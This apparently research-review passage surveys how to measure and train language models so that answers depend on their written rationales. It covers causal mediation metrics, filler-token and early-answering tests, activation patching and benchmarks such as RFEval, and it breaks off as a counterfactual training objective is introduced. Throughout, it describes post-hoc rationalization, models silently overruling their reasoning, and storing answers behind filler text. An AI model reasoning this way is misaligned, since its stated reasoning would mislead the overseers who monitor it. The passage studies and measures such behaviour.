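# Training language models so that their answers depend on their reasoning: counterfactual and causal-mediation objectives

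## What it means for an answer to depend on its rationale

Chain-of-thought prompting has a language model write out intermediate steps, called its rationale, before it gives an answer. Writing a rationale tends to raise accuracy on problems with several parts. It also lets users look for mistakes and developers search for signs of misconduct, but these checks are of little use if the rationale doesn't affect the answer. A model can write a sensible argument and then give the answer it would have given anyway, which researchers call post-hoc rationalization. Several groups have therefore designed fine-tuning objectives to increase faithfulness, which here means the degree to which the written rationale determines the answer.

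To test whether an answer depends on its rationale, one changes the rationale and checks whether the answer changes. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions whose answers depend on several unstated facts. GPT-4's rationale describes Poseidon as the Greek god of the sea, earthquakes and horses and Vulcan as the Roman god of fire, metalworking and the forge, and concludes that they represent different things, so the answer is no. GPT-4 also wrote an altered question that replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and a rationale concluding that those two gods share similar roles. The experimenter puts the Neptune rationale under the Vulcan question and checks whether the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

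A model's answer often does not depend on its rationale. Another StrategyQA question is whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA. GPT-4, ChatGPT and LLaMA-3-70B, an open model from Meta, all correctly answered "False". Paul and colleagues then gave the models a rationale in which the party was on the American register and people living in England could vote in the USA. LLaMA-3-70B switched to "True", while GPT-4 and ChatGPT stayed with "False", contradicting the rationale. Their answer is defensible because the inserted claims are untrue and "False" is correct, but the rationale does not explain why they gave it.

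### Two paths from question to answer

Causal mediation analysis, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out in a 2001 paper on direct and indirect effects, gives precise terms for this dependence. Let X be the question, R the rationale and Y the answer. The causal graph has an arrow from X to R because the model writes the rationale in response to the question. It has arrows from both X and R to Y because both are in the model's context when it produces the answer. The indirect effect is the part of the question's influence on the answer that passes through R, and the direct effect is the part that does not. If the rationale is purely a post-hoc rationalization, all of the influence is direct.

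To measure the two effects, Paul and colleagues start with a question X0 and its rationale R0, and with an altered question X1 and its rationale R1. They write the model's answer with two subscripts, the question first and the rationale after it. Y00 is the answer to X0 with R0, Y01 the answer to X0 with the swapped-in R1, and Y10 the answer to X1 with the old R0. Then

IE = Acc(Y00) − Acc(Y01)

DE = Acc(Y00) − Acc(Y10)

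where each accuracy is an average over the test set. Accuracy has to mean agreement with the correct answer to the original question X0, in the formula for DE as well. Only then does a high direct effect signify what Paul and colleagues take it to signify, namely that the question outweighs the rationale.

In an invented test of 100 yes/no questions, a model gets 80 right with its own rationales. With the same questions and swapped rationales it gets 50 right, so IE is 30 points. With the old rationales and altered questions, 70 of its answers still match the correct answers to the original questions, so DE is 10 points. Changing the rationale therefore affects this model's answers more than changing the question does. The two effects need not add up to 80. If neither change turned a wrong answer right, at least 40 of the 80 right answers stayed the same under each change made separately,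 and could change only if the question and rationale changed together.

The indirect effect (IE) cannot exceed the model's accuracy before the swap. Suppose another model gets 35 of the 100 questions right before the swap and 5 after it. Its IE is also 30, but it lost 30 of its 35 right answers, while the first model lost 30 of 80. Comparing two models, or one model before and after training, therefore requires the starting accuracy as well as the IE. IE also doesn't distinguish answers that follow the new rationale from other wrong answers. On an arithmetic problem, a strange rationale may lead the model to a number that neither rationale supports, and this counts towards IE exactly as if the model had followed the new rationale.

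The Poseidon example has another weakness. R1 is about Neptune, so a careful reader might well ignore it as irrelevant to the question about Vulcan. A cleaner intervention keeps the question fixed and changes the facts in the rationale, so that it describes Vulcan as the god of the sea. A rationale altered to argue for a different answer to the same question is called a counterfactual rationale, and much of the training work relies on such rationales.

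### Why ordinary training leaves the direct path open

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a pretrained model's weights to make a set of example texts more likely. When each example consists of a question X, a rationale R and an answer Y, the loss is −log P(R, Y | X), which splits into −log P(R | X) and −log P(Y | X, R). The first term trains the model to write the rationale, and the second trains it to answer given the question and rationale. The second term does not determine which of the two the model uses to reach the answer. One model could ignore R and put probability 0.95 on the right answer from X alone, while another could ignore X and put 0.95 on it from R alone. Both would have a loss of about 0.05 on this term. Their predictions differ only when X and R point to different answers, and ordinary training data contain no such examples, because every rationale leads to the answer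 that follows it. Given a counterfactual rationale, the first model still puts 0.95 on the old answer, while the second puts 0.95 on the new one. Paul and colleagues call the first model's behavior a reasoning shortcut, and their method, FRODO, trains against it with counterfactual rationales. Models that use R can also take a shortcut. In multiple-choice data the rationale often contains the answer, and Paul and colleagues observed that fine-tuned models learn to copy it.

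Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the single target text with a pair, one output preferred over the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Training begins from an SFT model, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the reference. For an output O, define a score s(O) = β · (log P(O | X) − log Pref(O | X)), which rises as the trained model makes O more likely than the reference model does; β is a constant that sets the scale. For a preferred output Ow and a dispreferred output Ol the loss is

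L = −log σ(s(Ow) − s(Ol))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the trained model and the reference are identical, both scores are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, for every pair. Each update then makes Ow more likely and Ol less likely, with a weight that is large when the scores rank the pair the wrong way round and shrinks as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. All the information about what to prefer sits in the pairs. If both members are rationales, one sound and one unsound, the model learns to write sounder rationales, and the loss puts no pressure on what it does with them afterwards.

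Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method, so it needs a score for each output and no target text. The model writes a group of outputs for one question, each with its own rationale and answer. A reward function gives output i a reward r_i, and the algorithm turns this into an advantage by comparison with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

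Every token of the output receives the same advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule limits the gain from changing a token's probability by a large amount in a single update, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the DeepSeek report that introduced the method, describes a run with 64 outputs per question and a trained reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out a simpler version, in which a checker awards 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other. If two outputs out of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. The +1.73 applies to the whole output, including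 the rationale, whether or not the rationale helped produce the answer. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the group provides no reward signal. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several variants of the method, including Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO, which loosens the clipping.

The three techniques also differ in where their training text comes from. SFT text usually comes from people or a larger model. DPO pairs are normally sampled from the SFT model once, before training, whereas GRPO samples from the current model. In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on correct outputs from the current model did about as well early on as fine-tuning on correct outputs from the starting model, and clearly better later. This matters for objectives that alter rationales, because a set of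 altered rationales made at the start may no longer resemble what the model writes later in training.

### Twelve models in 2024

Paul and colleagues measured the two effects on 500 StrategyQA questions, 300 grade-school maths word problems from GSM8K and 175 questions about cause and effect. GPT-4 rewrote the StrategyQA and cause-and-effect questions so that their answers changed, a script replaced the numbers in the GSM8K problems, and the researchers removed bad rewrites by hand. They measured the effects for ChatGPT and GPT-4 using each model's own rationales. In a larger comparison of twelve models, they gave every model rationales from GPT-4, and they call the effects measured this way the controlled indirect effect (CIE) and the controlled direct effect (CDE).

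The best-known result from this work is that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given counterfactual rationales. GPT-4's indirect effects with its own rationales were 40.0 on StrategyQA, 21.0 on GSM8K and 29.1 on the causal questions. Their mean is 30.0, so the figure is probably a loss of 30 accuracy points rather than the share of answers that changed. The effect was low on GSM8K because GPT-4 treated the altered steps as mistakes and went on to write correct ones. The metric counts this as a failure to use the rationale, although a person checking a colleague's sums would do the same. ChatGPT, the weaker model, had an indirect effect of 56.3 on the same problems.

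Six of the twelve models show the spread in the controlled setting:

| Model | StrategyQA CIE | StrategyQA CDE | GSM8K CIE | GSM8K CDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 24.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 8.4 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 36.7 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 26.6 | 30.6 | 57.2 | 5.2 |
| ChatGPT | 2.6 | 13.6 | 57.8 | 16.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 26.1 | 27.3 | 62.6 | 14.7 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 36.9 | 35.7 | 31.2 | 12.2 |

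LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K is the extreme case. Swapping the rationale made almost no difference, with an indirect effect of 1.4. Low accuracy cannot explain this, because the direct effect of 36.7 means that the model originally got at least 36.7% of the problems right. The same model without chat training had a direct effect of 27.5 and an indirect effect of 8.5, and Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage faithful reasoning. Their results support this only in part. ChatGPT and Stable Vicuna were also trained on human feedback, yet their GSM8K answers depend heavily on the rationale. Stable Vicuna's indirect effect is 45.1 and its direct effect is 2.4. There is no clean trend with size either. LLaMA-3-70B's GSM8K answers depend on the rationale far more than LLaMA-2-7B's do, while GPT-4's answers depend on its rationales less than ChatGPT's do.

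On GSM8K the indirect effect mostly fell as problems needed more steps. For LLaMA-3-70B it went from 66.9 on two-step problems to 37.5 on six-step problems and 0 on seven-step ones. For ChatGPT it was 65.6, 21 and 25 at the same lengths, with a rise to 61.2 at four steps. Paul and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning is less faithful. The ceiling described above may explain part of the fall, since models get fewer long problems right and so have fewer right answers to lose. There are also few seven-step problems, because the 300 problems are spread over six lengths.

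Some of the altered rationales were also poor. One question asks whether a wandering albatross, which can travel 15,000 km over the sea, could fly the 7,670 km from Bucharest to New York without resting. The counterfactual rationale is only that the bird could not do so *if* the distance were more than 15,000 km. GPT-4 and ChatGPT switched to "False", which Paul and colleagues mark as faithful. They mark LLaMA-3-70B as unfaithful for staying with "True", although the condition is false and so the rationale gives no reason to change the answer.

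Audits from 2026 still find that the dependence of answers on rationales varies across tasks, and in one of them it grew with difficulty. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step in rationales that had led Gemma-2-9B to right answers. The error carried through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K and in 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which the model is weaker.

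### Dependence, correctness and internal computation

The objectives in this literature act on dependence, meaning whether the answer changes when the rationale changes. Claims about these objectives are easily mistaken for two stronger claims, that the rationale is correct and that it describes the network's internal computation.

A model can write a correct rationale that its answer doesn't depend on, or base its answer on a rationale that is wrong. Paul and colleagues judged GPT-4's rationales by hand and found 94% correct on StrategyQA, 82% on GSM8K and 65% on the causal questions. Yet the indirect effect was lower on GSM8K than on the causal questions, where the rationales were worse. In one of their examples, about a kitten scratching a carpet, a fine-tuned model wrote that scratching a surface generates heat, then that it generates less heat, and still picked the right option. Conversely,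 a model that follows its rationale perfectly will follow a bad one to a wrong answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) draws a related distinction between the earlier steps that a model's behaviour shows it relies on and those that would logically suffice to justify the next step. A reader can judge whether steps suffice by reading them, but finding out which ones the model relies on takes an experiment.

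Internal computation is harder to measure. Paul and colleagues concede that their metric does not evaluate the model's real internal reasoning, and Jia and Mu likewise limit their claim to the step from rationale to answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tried to examine internal computation in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chains of lookups among invented names and changed one intermediate name in two ways. Editing the name in the text changed the final answer to the one the new name implied in 88.2% of cases. Replacing the network's activations (its internal numerical states) at that step, with the text unchanged, did so in 76.9%. They advise treating scores from text edits as upper bounds on how much the stated step contributes to the computation. They also caution that the two interventions differ somewhat, because the model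 can reread edited text but not an altered activation.

*Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) reports almost the opposite result for the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on StrategyQA. Replacing the activations at the rationale's tokens with activations from a run without a rationale did no more damage, at any layer, than replacing activations at random positions. The tasks differ, however. A model can hardly solve an invented lookup chain without using its own intermediate results, but it may be able to answer a StrategyQA question from memory. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also point out that their method can miss a real dependence on the rationale. If the network copies the rationale's content to other positions in its early layers, replacing the activations at the original positions in later layers has no effect, even though the answer came from the rationale.

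## Tests of whether an answer depends on its rationale

A model may change its answer to match a rationale even when it can answer without one. For example, a model that knows which gas plants take in will answer "carbon dioxide" with no rationale, but may switch to "oxygen" when an experimenter inserts a rationale arguing for oxygen. Swapping in a counterfactual rationale tests whether the answer follows the rationale, while removing the rationale tests whether the model needs it to reach the answer. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second, so anyone training for faithfulness has to decide beforehand which property the training should produce.

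### Swapping or removing the whole rationale

The controlled indirect effect (CIE) and controlled direct effect (CDE) exist in two versions. Paul and colleagues report differences in accuracy, in points. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, count changed answers instead:

CIE = share of questions whose answer changes when a counterfactual rationale replaces R and X stays the same

CDE = share of questions whose answer changes when a counterfactual question replaces X and R stays the same

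Both shares run from 0 to 1. A high CIE means that answers follow the rationale, and a low CDE means that they depend little on the question once the rationale is fixed. The share of changed answers and the change in accuracy cannot be calculated from each other. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. After the swap, 20 right answers turn wrong, 10 wrong answers turn right and 15 change from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy falls from 60 to 50, an indirect effect of 10 points, but 45 answers changed, so the share is 0.45. The share can reach 1 at any accuracy, even if the model gets only 30% of questions right.

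A model can get perfect scores on both measures, a CIE of 1 and a CDE of 0, by copying B from the sentence "so the answer is B" at the end of the rationale. Its answers then depend on the text, but the steps before that sentence could be nonsense. CDE also penalizes a model for sensibly ignoring a rationale about Vulcan and answering the question when the question is about Neptune.

Two older tests, which Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023, remove text. In the filler-token test the experimenter replaces the whole rationale with dots, and the score is the share of answers that change. In the early-answering test the experimenter cuts the rationale off after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to all N sentences and asks for an answer each time. Let c(k) be 1 if the answer after k sentences matches the answer after all of them, and 0 otherwise. Then

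EA = 1 − (area under c, with the horizontal axis scaled to length 1)

averaged over the questions. Take a rationale of four sentences and the usual trapezoid rule for areas. If the model reaches its final answer after the first sentence, c is 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and EA is 0.125. If it gets there only after the last sentence, EA is 0.875. A high score on either test shows that the model could not have given the same answer without the text.

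Wang and colleagues ran all four tests on models that had no faithfulness training. ARC-Easy contains school science questions, and LogiQA contains logic puzzles in prose.

| Model and data | Accuracy (%) | CIE | CDE | Filler tokens | Early answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 92.2 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LogiQA | 45.0 | 0.946 | 0.104 | 0.396 | 0.299 |
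| Llama-3.1-8B, StrategyQA | 60.8 | 0.612 | 0.382 | 0.708 | 0.324 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Easy | 96.4 | 0.886 | 0.404 | 0.542 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 74.0 | 0.628 | 0.198 | 0.926 | 0.273 |

On ARC-Easy, Llama-3.1-8B changes 96% of its answers when the rationale argues for a different answer and 4% when the rationale is removed. It follows rationales but does not need them, as one would expect of a model that already knows school science. On StrategyQA, removing the rationale has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues combine the four scores into a geometric mean, the fourth root of FT × EA × CIE × (1 − CDE), where FT is the filler-token score. Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.165 on ARC-Easy, which makes it look unfaithful even though its answers follow almost any rationale.

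The filler-token test can also give a high score when the dots merely confuse the model. StrategyQA answers are yes or no, so a model that guessed would change its answer only about half the time. Qwen3-8B's score of 0.926 is far above that, possibly because the dots often led to no valid answer, which would count as a change. On ARC-Easy, dots changed 54% of the same model's answers, while cutting the rationale short changed hardly any. Early answering has a similar fault, since a sentence that stops halfway is also unusual input. It can also err the other way, giving a low score to a model that states its conclusion in the first sentence and relies on it entirely.

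### Altering one part of the rationale

Counterfactual outcome sensitivity (COS) makes a smaller change. The experimenter takes the questions that the model answers correctly, alters one logical element of each rationale, such as a "not" or a comparison, and asks for the answer again:

COS = (correctly answered questions whose answer changes) / (correctly answered questions)

A high COS suggests that the answer responds to the logic of the rationale, but it could also come from a brittle model that changes its answer whenever the wording changes. A companion score, SIS, therefore uses harmless paraphrases, which should not change the answer. If a logical edit changes 60 of 80 correct answers and a paraphrase changes 50 of the same 80, most of the apparent sensitivity to logic may be sensitivity to wording. Even together, the two scores don't show whether the model reads every step, because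 an edit near the conclusion can change the answer of a model that reads only the conclusion. The set of correctly answered questions also changes during training, so COS values from before and after training may be based on different questions.

Other tests replace a single step and count how many steps matter:

score = average over rationales of (steps whose replacement changes the answer) / (all steps)

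What happens to the later steps makes a large difference. In one version they stay as they were. If step 2 works out that three boxes hold 12 pens and step 3 multiplies 12 by the price, replacing step 2 leaves the 12 in step 3, and the model can carry on from there. A low score therefore doesn't show that step 2 was idle when the model wrote it. Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues (2025), in *FRIT*, delete the later steps and have the model write new ones, so that a change can spread. Lanham and colleagues' test of adding mistakes, which puts an error into the rationale, likewise has the model write the rest anew. Swaroop and colleagues replace the step with an unrelated fact, which they rewrite in the style of the original. They scored untrained models both ways, and the results, in percent, show how far the versions diverge:

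| Model and data | Accuracy | Score, later steps rewritten | Score, later steps unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 35.0 | 63.2 | 24.1 |
| Mistral-7B, SVAMP | 82.0 | 43.9 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 27.4 | 83.9 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 91.4 | 32.9 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 95.5 | 26.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 44.0 | 39.6 | 47.4 |

SVAMP, like GSM8K, is a set of arithmetic word problems. Mistral-7B, the weaker model, has the higher score on all three datasets and in both versions. This may mean that it relies more on its steps, but a model that is confused by an irrelevant sentence would produce the same pattern. The StrategyQA rows also look doubtful. Random guessing would get about half of these yes/no questions right, so an accuracy of 27.4% suggests that many outputs matched neither answer. Swaroop and colleagues use a separate language-inference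 model to compare answers and accept two as equal only when that model is more than 90% confident. Failing to match two equivalent answers counts as a changed answer and raises the score.

### Predicting the answer from the rationale

Simulatability tests leave the model alone and ask whether its rationale helps an outsider predict its answer. The usual score is LAS, short for leakage-adjusted simulatability. Paul and colleagues train small T5 models as simulators and compute

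LAS = Acc(X, R → Y′) − Acc(X → Y′)

where Y′ is the answer that the model under test actually gave, right or wrong. If the simulators predict 70% of its answers from the questions alone and 85% when they also see the rationales, the score is 15 points. A high score shows that the rationale carries information about the answer.

A high leakage-adjusted simulatability score does not show that the model used its rationale. A model that settles on an answer first and then writes "the answer must be B because" followed by anything would be easy to simulate. The leakage adjustment is meant for rationales that give the answer away like this, but the formula Paul and colleagues use omits this adjustment. The score also depends on how predictable the model's answers are from the question alone. When the simulators already get 95% right without the rationale, the score cannot exceed 5 points.

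### Measures taken inside the network

When a language model writes its answer, its attention mechanism draws on the tokens of both the question and the rationale. An attention mask can block either source. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compare the answer probabilities with and without such masks:

KL-DE = D(p(Y | X, R) ‖ p(Y | R))

KL-Nec = D(p(Y | X, R) ‖ p(Y | X))

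D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. KL-DE measures how much hiding the question changes the answer, so lower is better. KL-Nec measures how much hiding the rationale changes it, so higher is better. Suppose a model choosing between options A and B gives A a probability of 0.99 when it sees both the question and the rationale. If hiding the question lowers that probability to 0.90, the divergence is 0.07. If hiding the question lowers it to 0.01, the divergence is 4.5.

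The masks do not completely separate the question from the rationale. The network computes its activations at the rationale tokens while the question is visible, so these activations still carry information about the question after a mask cuts the answer off from it. Wang and colleagues note this about their own mask. A model could therefore work out the answer from the question early on, store it in the activations at the rationale tokens, and get an excellent KL-DE with a meaningless rationale.

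Jia and colleagues also use gradients, which show how strongly a tiny change to each token would affect the answer. Let g_t be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the embedding (the numerical representation) of token t. Then

Grad-DE = (sum of g_t over the tokens of X) / (sum of g_t over all tokens)

Grad-Nec = (sum of g_t over the tokens of R) / (sum of g_t over all tokens)

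A high Grad-Nec means that the answer is most sensitive to the rationale. Because the formula sums over tokens, a model might raise its score just by writing longer rationales. Gradients also measure the effect of very small changes, and a model may respond quite differently to a whole counterfactual argument.

Another measure, H_q(Y | R), is the uncertainty about the answer that remains when a separate reference model q reads only the rationale. Low uncertainty shows that the rationale contains enough to determine the answer. Like LAS, it is not evidence that the model used the rationale. If the rationale ends by stating the answer, the uncertainty will be close to zero.

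For questions that contain a hint, Jia and colleagues have a more direct test. They change the hint once in the question and once in the rationale, for instance by flipping the sign of a number or doubling it, and measure how far the answer probabilities move each time. If K_X is the movement from the change in the question and K_R the movement from the change in the rationale, the score is

(K_R − K_X) / (K_R + K_X)

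The score runs from −1, where only the question affects the answer, to 1, where only the rationale does. A model that copies the last number in its rationale as its answer would score close to 1.

The CoT Mediation Index builds on activation patching, the method of replacing activations that Sathyanarayanan and colleagues used on Qwen3-4B. It compares the drop in performance from patching the rationale tokens with the drop from patching control positions, since almost any replacement does some damage. The index is high when the rationale positions matter much more than the controls, and near zero when they don't, as in that StrategyQA experiment. A high value shows that the computation passes through those positions, but not that it passes through the words, because a model that stores an answer there while writing filler would also score high.

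*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) instead tests whether a rationale reflects concepts that support the answer. It identifies internal features, or concepts, that are active both when the model answers directly and when it writes a rationale. It then subtracts these shared concepts from the network's activations in the direct-answer run and measures how much the answer's probability drops. A large drop suggests that these concepts support the answer. The test uses only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a rationale, which are the cases where the answer may not need one. A model that ignores its rationale could score high as long as the rationale describes its direct answer well, so the test is a poor check on training meant to increase dependence.

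### How often the answer changes when nothing is altered

Many of these tests count changed answers, and a sampled answer can change without any alteration. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, with a setting called the temperature that controls how random the choice is. If p_i is the probability of answer i, two independent samples differ with probability

1 − (p_1² + p_2² + …)

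If a model answers "yes" to a yes/no question 90% of the time, two independently sampled answers differ with probability 0.18. At 70%, the probability is 0.42, so a model that ignored its rationale completely would appear to have a CIE of 0.42 on such questions.

Sampling alone can change a model's answer, so the test should also be run once with the original rationale in place, and the rate of change reported next to the score. If the model rewrites later steps in the test, the control has to keep the original step and let the model rewrite everything after it at the same temperature. Swaroop and colleagues sample at temperature 0.8 and compare the answer after the replacement with the original answer, without this control. Some unknown part of Mistral-7B's 63.2% score on their GSM8K test is therefore ordinary variation, and probably not a small part, because the model solves only 35% of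 the problems.

Wang and colleagues sample at temperature 0.7 and also define their scores as raw shares of changed answers, so the scores include changes caused by random sampling. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, their results show that this effect is small. Replacing the rationale with dots changes only 4.2% of answers, so two independent samples with the original rationale can differ on at most about twice that share, 8.4%. The model's CIE of 0.962 on the same data must then be almost entirely an effect of swapping the rationale. The StrategyQA scores don't support the same conclusion.

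Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, removes sampling noise. A trivial edit can still change the answer when two options are nearly tied, so a paraphrase control remains useful. Comparing the answer's probability before and after altering the rationale avoids most of this problem but requires access to the probabilities.

### Which tests recognize the right rationale

Checking a test requires rationales whose faithfulness is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create them by changing what a model believes. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they give one copy of the model the information that she is a researcher and another copy the information that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons, so the explanation that mentions a researcher is faithful for the first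 copy and unfaithful for the second. A test passes on this pair if it gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Its diagnosticity is the share of pairs on which it passes, which would be 0.50 for guessing.

Zaman and Srivastava tried seven tests on four tasks with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Diagnosticity for four tests that alter the rationale was as follows on three of the tasks:

| Test | Fact check, Qwen | Fact check, Gemma | Object counting, Qwen | Object counting, Gemma | Multi-step, Qwen | Multi-step, Gemma |
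|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |

No test beat guessing significantly in all eight combinations of task and model. Paraphrasing beat guessing significantly in five, by small margins. The filler-token test did very well on fact checking with Qwen and very badly with Gemma. No test beat guessing significantly on the multi-step task. Larger Qwen models, up to 72 billion parameters, brought no consistent improvement. Wang and colleagues chose the filler-token and early-answering tests, citing the conference version of this study as evidence that the two are among the most reliable. The February 2025 preprint, the source of the figures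 above, does not support that choice.

The scores in the table use the change in the answer's probability. Counting only whether the answer changed reduces diagnosticity almost to zero. For filler tokens with Qwen on fact checking, it falls from 0.824 to 0.008. Most of this drop probably comes from ties, since a yes-or-no score often gives both explanations the same value and a tie counts as a failure. Probabilities are still preferable, because a test that ties on nearly every pair cannot tell good rationales from bad ones.

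The benchmark's edits may not have worked on the analogy task, where the supposedly faithful explanation was more natural to the edited models than the unfaithful one in fewer than half the pairs. The benchmark also defines faithfulness more strictly than dependence on the text. Both explanations in a pair lead to "no", and a model might follow either one if it appeared in the context. A CIE test could measure this dependence soundly and still fail to identify which explanation matches the model's beliefs. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using these tests to learn what the model really thinks than against using them to compare dependence before and after training.

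Jia and colleagues also checked their measures against the judgments of four frontier models. They added hints to graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark and kept the questions on which the hint changed the model's answer. The judges rated a rationale faithful if it openly acknowledged the hint's influence. They rated 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's rationales faithful, compared with 54.3% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's. The remaining uncertainty H_q(Y | R), Grad-DE and Grad-Nec ranked the two models in the same order as the judges. KL-Nec ranked them in the opposite order, and the difference was statistically significant.

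The hint may explain the reversal. It stays visible in the question when the mask hides the rationale, so a model that follows the hint and admits it may give the same answer without its rationale. Hiding the rationale then changes little, so KL-Nec is low even though the rationale was honest. On a model that Jia and colleagues had trained to repair code, KL-DE rose and fell with the certainty of the answers, and they concluded that it did not cleanly track reliance on the question. Grad-DE varied much more smoothly, and they made the gradient measures their main ones.

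This is weak evidence for the gradient measures. With only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time. Also, the judges assessed whether the rationale mentions the hint, but a model can mention a hint even if its written reasoning doesn't determine its answer.

### The right response to a wrong rationale

Every test that inserts a wrong rationale assumes something about how the model should respond. CIE and COS assume it should follow the rationale. This is reasonable if the goal is to predict what a model will do from its rationale, since a model that quietly overrules its text is hard to monitor. But a model that notices the mistake is more useful for getting correct answers. GPT-4's indirect effect on GSM8K was low partly because it noticed such mistakes.

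A model might also keep its answer but become less confident in it. If a counterfactual rationale lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.95 to 0.60, counting changed answers shows no effect, while probability-based measures show a large one. Keeping the answer with less confidence is arguably sensible when the model has independent grounds for it and the rationale gives a reason for doubt.

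Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, try to credit a model for correcting a mistake as long as it does so openly. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. For each problem OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed piece of reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. The experimenters place it at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue, with greedy decoding. A second o3-based step then reads off the stance of each part of the output, meaning the answer for which it argues. A model passes on a problem if

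1. the normal output is consistent, so that reasoning, explanation and answer share a stance or the text justifies any change of stance,
2. the output after the insertion is consistent in the same sense, counting the inserted reasoning as part of it, and
3. the stance of either the new reasoning or the new answer differs from its counterpart in the normal output.

The test counts only problems where the inserted reasoning disagrees with the model's normal reasoning. This excludes about a quarter of cases overall and more than half in the paper-review task.

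A model that follows the flawed reasoning to its wrong answer passes. A model that drops the flawed reasoning without comment and gives its usual answer fails the second condition, and Han and colleagues call this a silent correction. If the model corrects the flaw openly, the result depends on where it does so. It passes if its new reasoning accepts the flaw and its final explanation then identifies and corrects it. If the new reasoning identifies the flaw immediately and returns to the original answer, the output is consistent, but neither stance has changed, so the model fails on a literal reading of the third condition. The benchmark therefore appears to penalize the most direct kind of open correction.

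Across twelve open models, 49.7% of outputs failed the test. The pass rate was 73.3% for Qwen3-32B and 27.5% for gpt-oss-120b. Most failures were due to inconsistency after the insertion, and comparatively few to a lack of any influence. Pass rates were lowest for code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest for legal questions (70.2%). Han and colleagues attribute this gap to the number of defensible routes to an answer. A model must correct a mistake in a calculation to reach the right result, and models often do this silently, whereas a legal argument can continue from a doubtful premise. After adjustment for model and task, the correlation between accuracy and pass rate was 0.09 and not statistically significant.

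In the two model families where Han and colleagues could compare variants, adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning lowered the pass rate, from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. The researchers suggest that rewards for format and correct answers give the model no incentive to keep its reasoning and its answer consistent.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, test the draft that a reasoning model writes before its answer separately from the answer itself. They insert counterfactual steps into the draft and check whether later steps and the draft's conclusion respond. They also alter the reasoning that concludes the draft and check whether the final answer agrees with it and depends on it. The six models they tested responded to some inserted steps and not to others, and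 their final answers often differed from the draft's conclusion. Separate tests can show whether a model corrects a mistake in the draft, where a reader can see the correction, or only in the answer, which the draft then no longer explains. The CIE is the same in both cases if the answer does not change.

None of these insertions works reliably on proprietary models, because their providers often use integrity checks, such as signatures, that prevent outsiders from editing the reasoning. Han and colleagues tried inserting the flawed reasoning in a conversation instead, but the models frequently took it for something the user had written, in which case the test measures how they treat a user's argument rather than their own.

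## Training the answer on rationales that argue for a different answer

The most direct remedy for the reasoning shortcut is to supply the conflicting examples that ordinary training data lack. For each question X, a developer prepares a correct rationale Rw with the correct answer Yw, and a counterfactual rationale Rl with the wrong answer Yl that it argues for. The model trains on both:

L = −log P(Yw | X, Rw) − log P(Yl | X, Rl)

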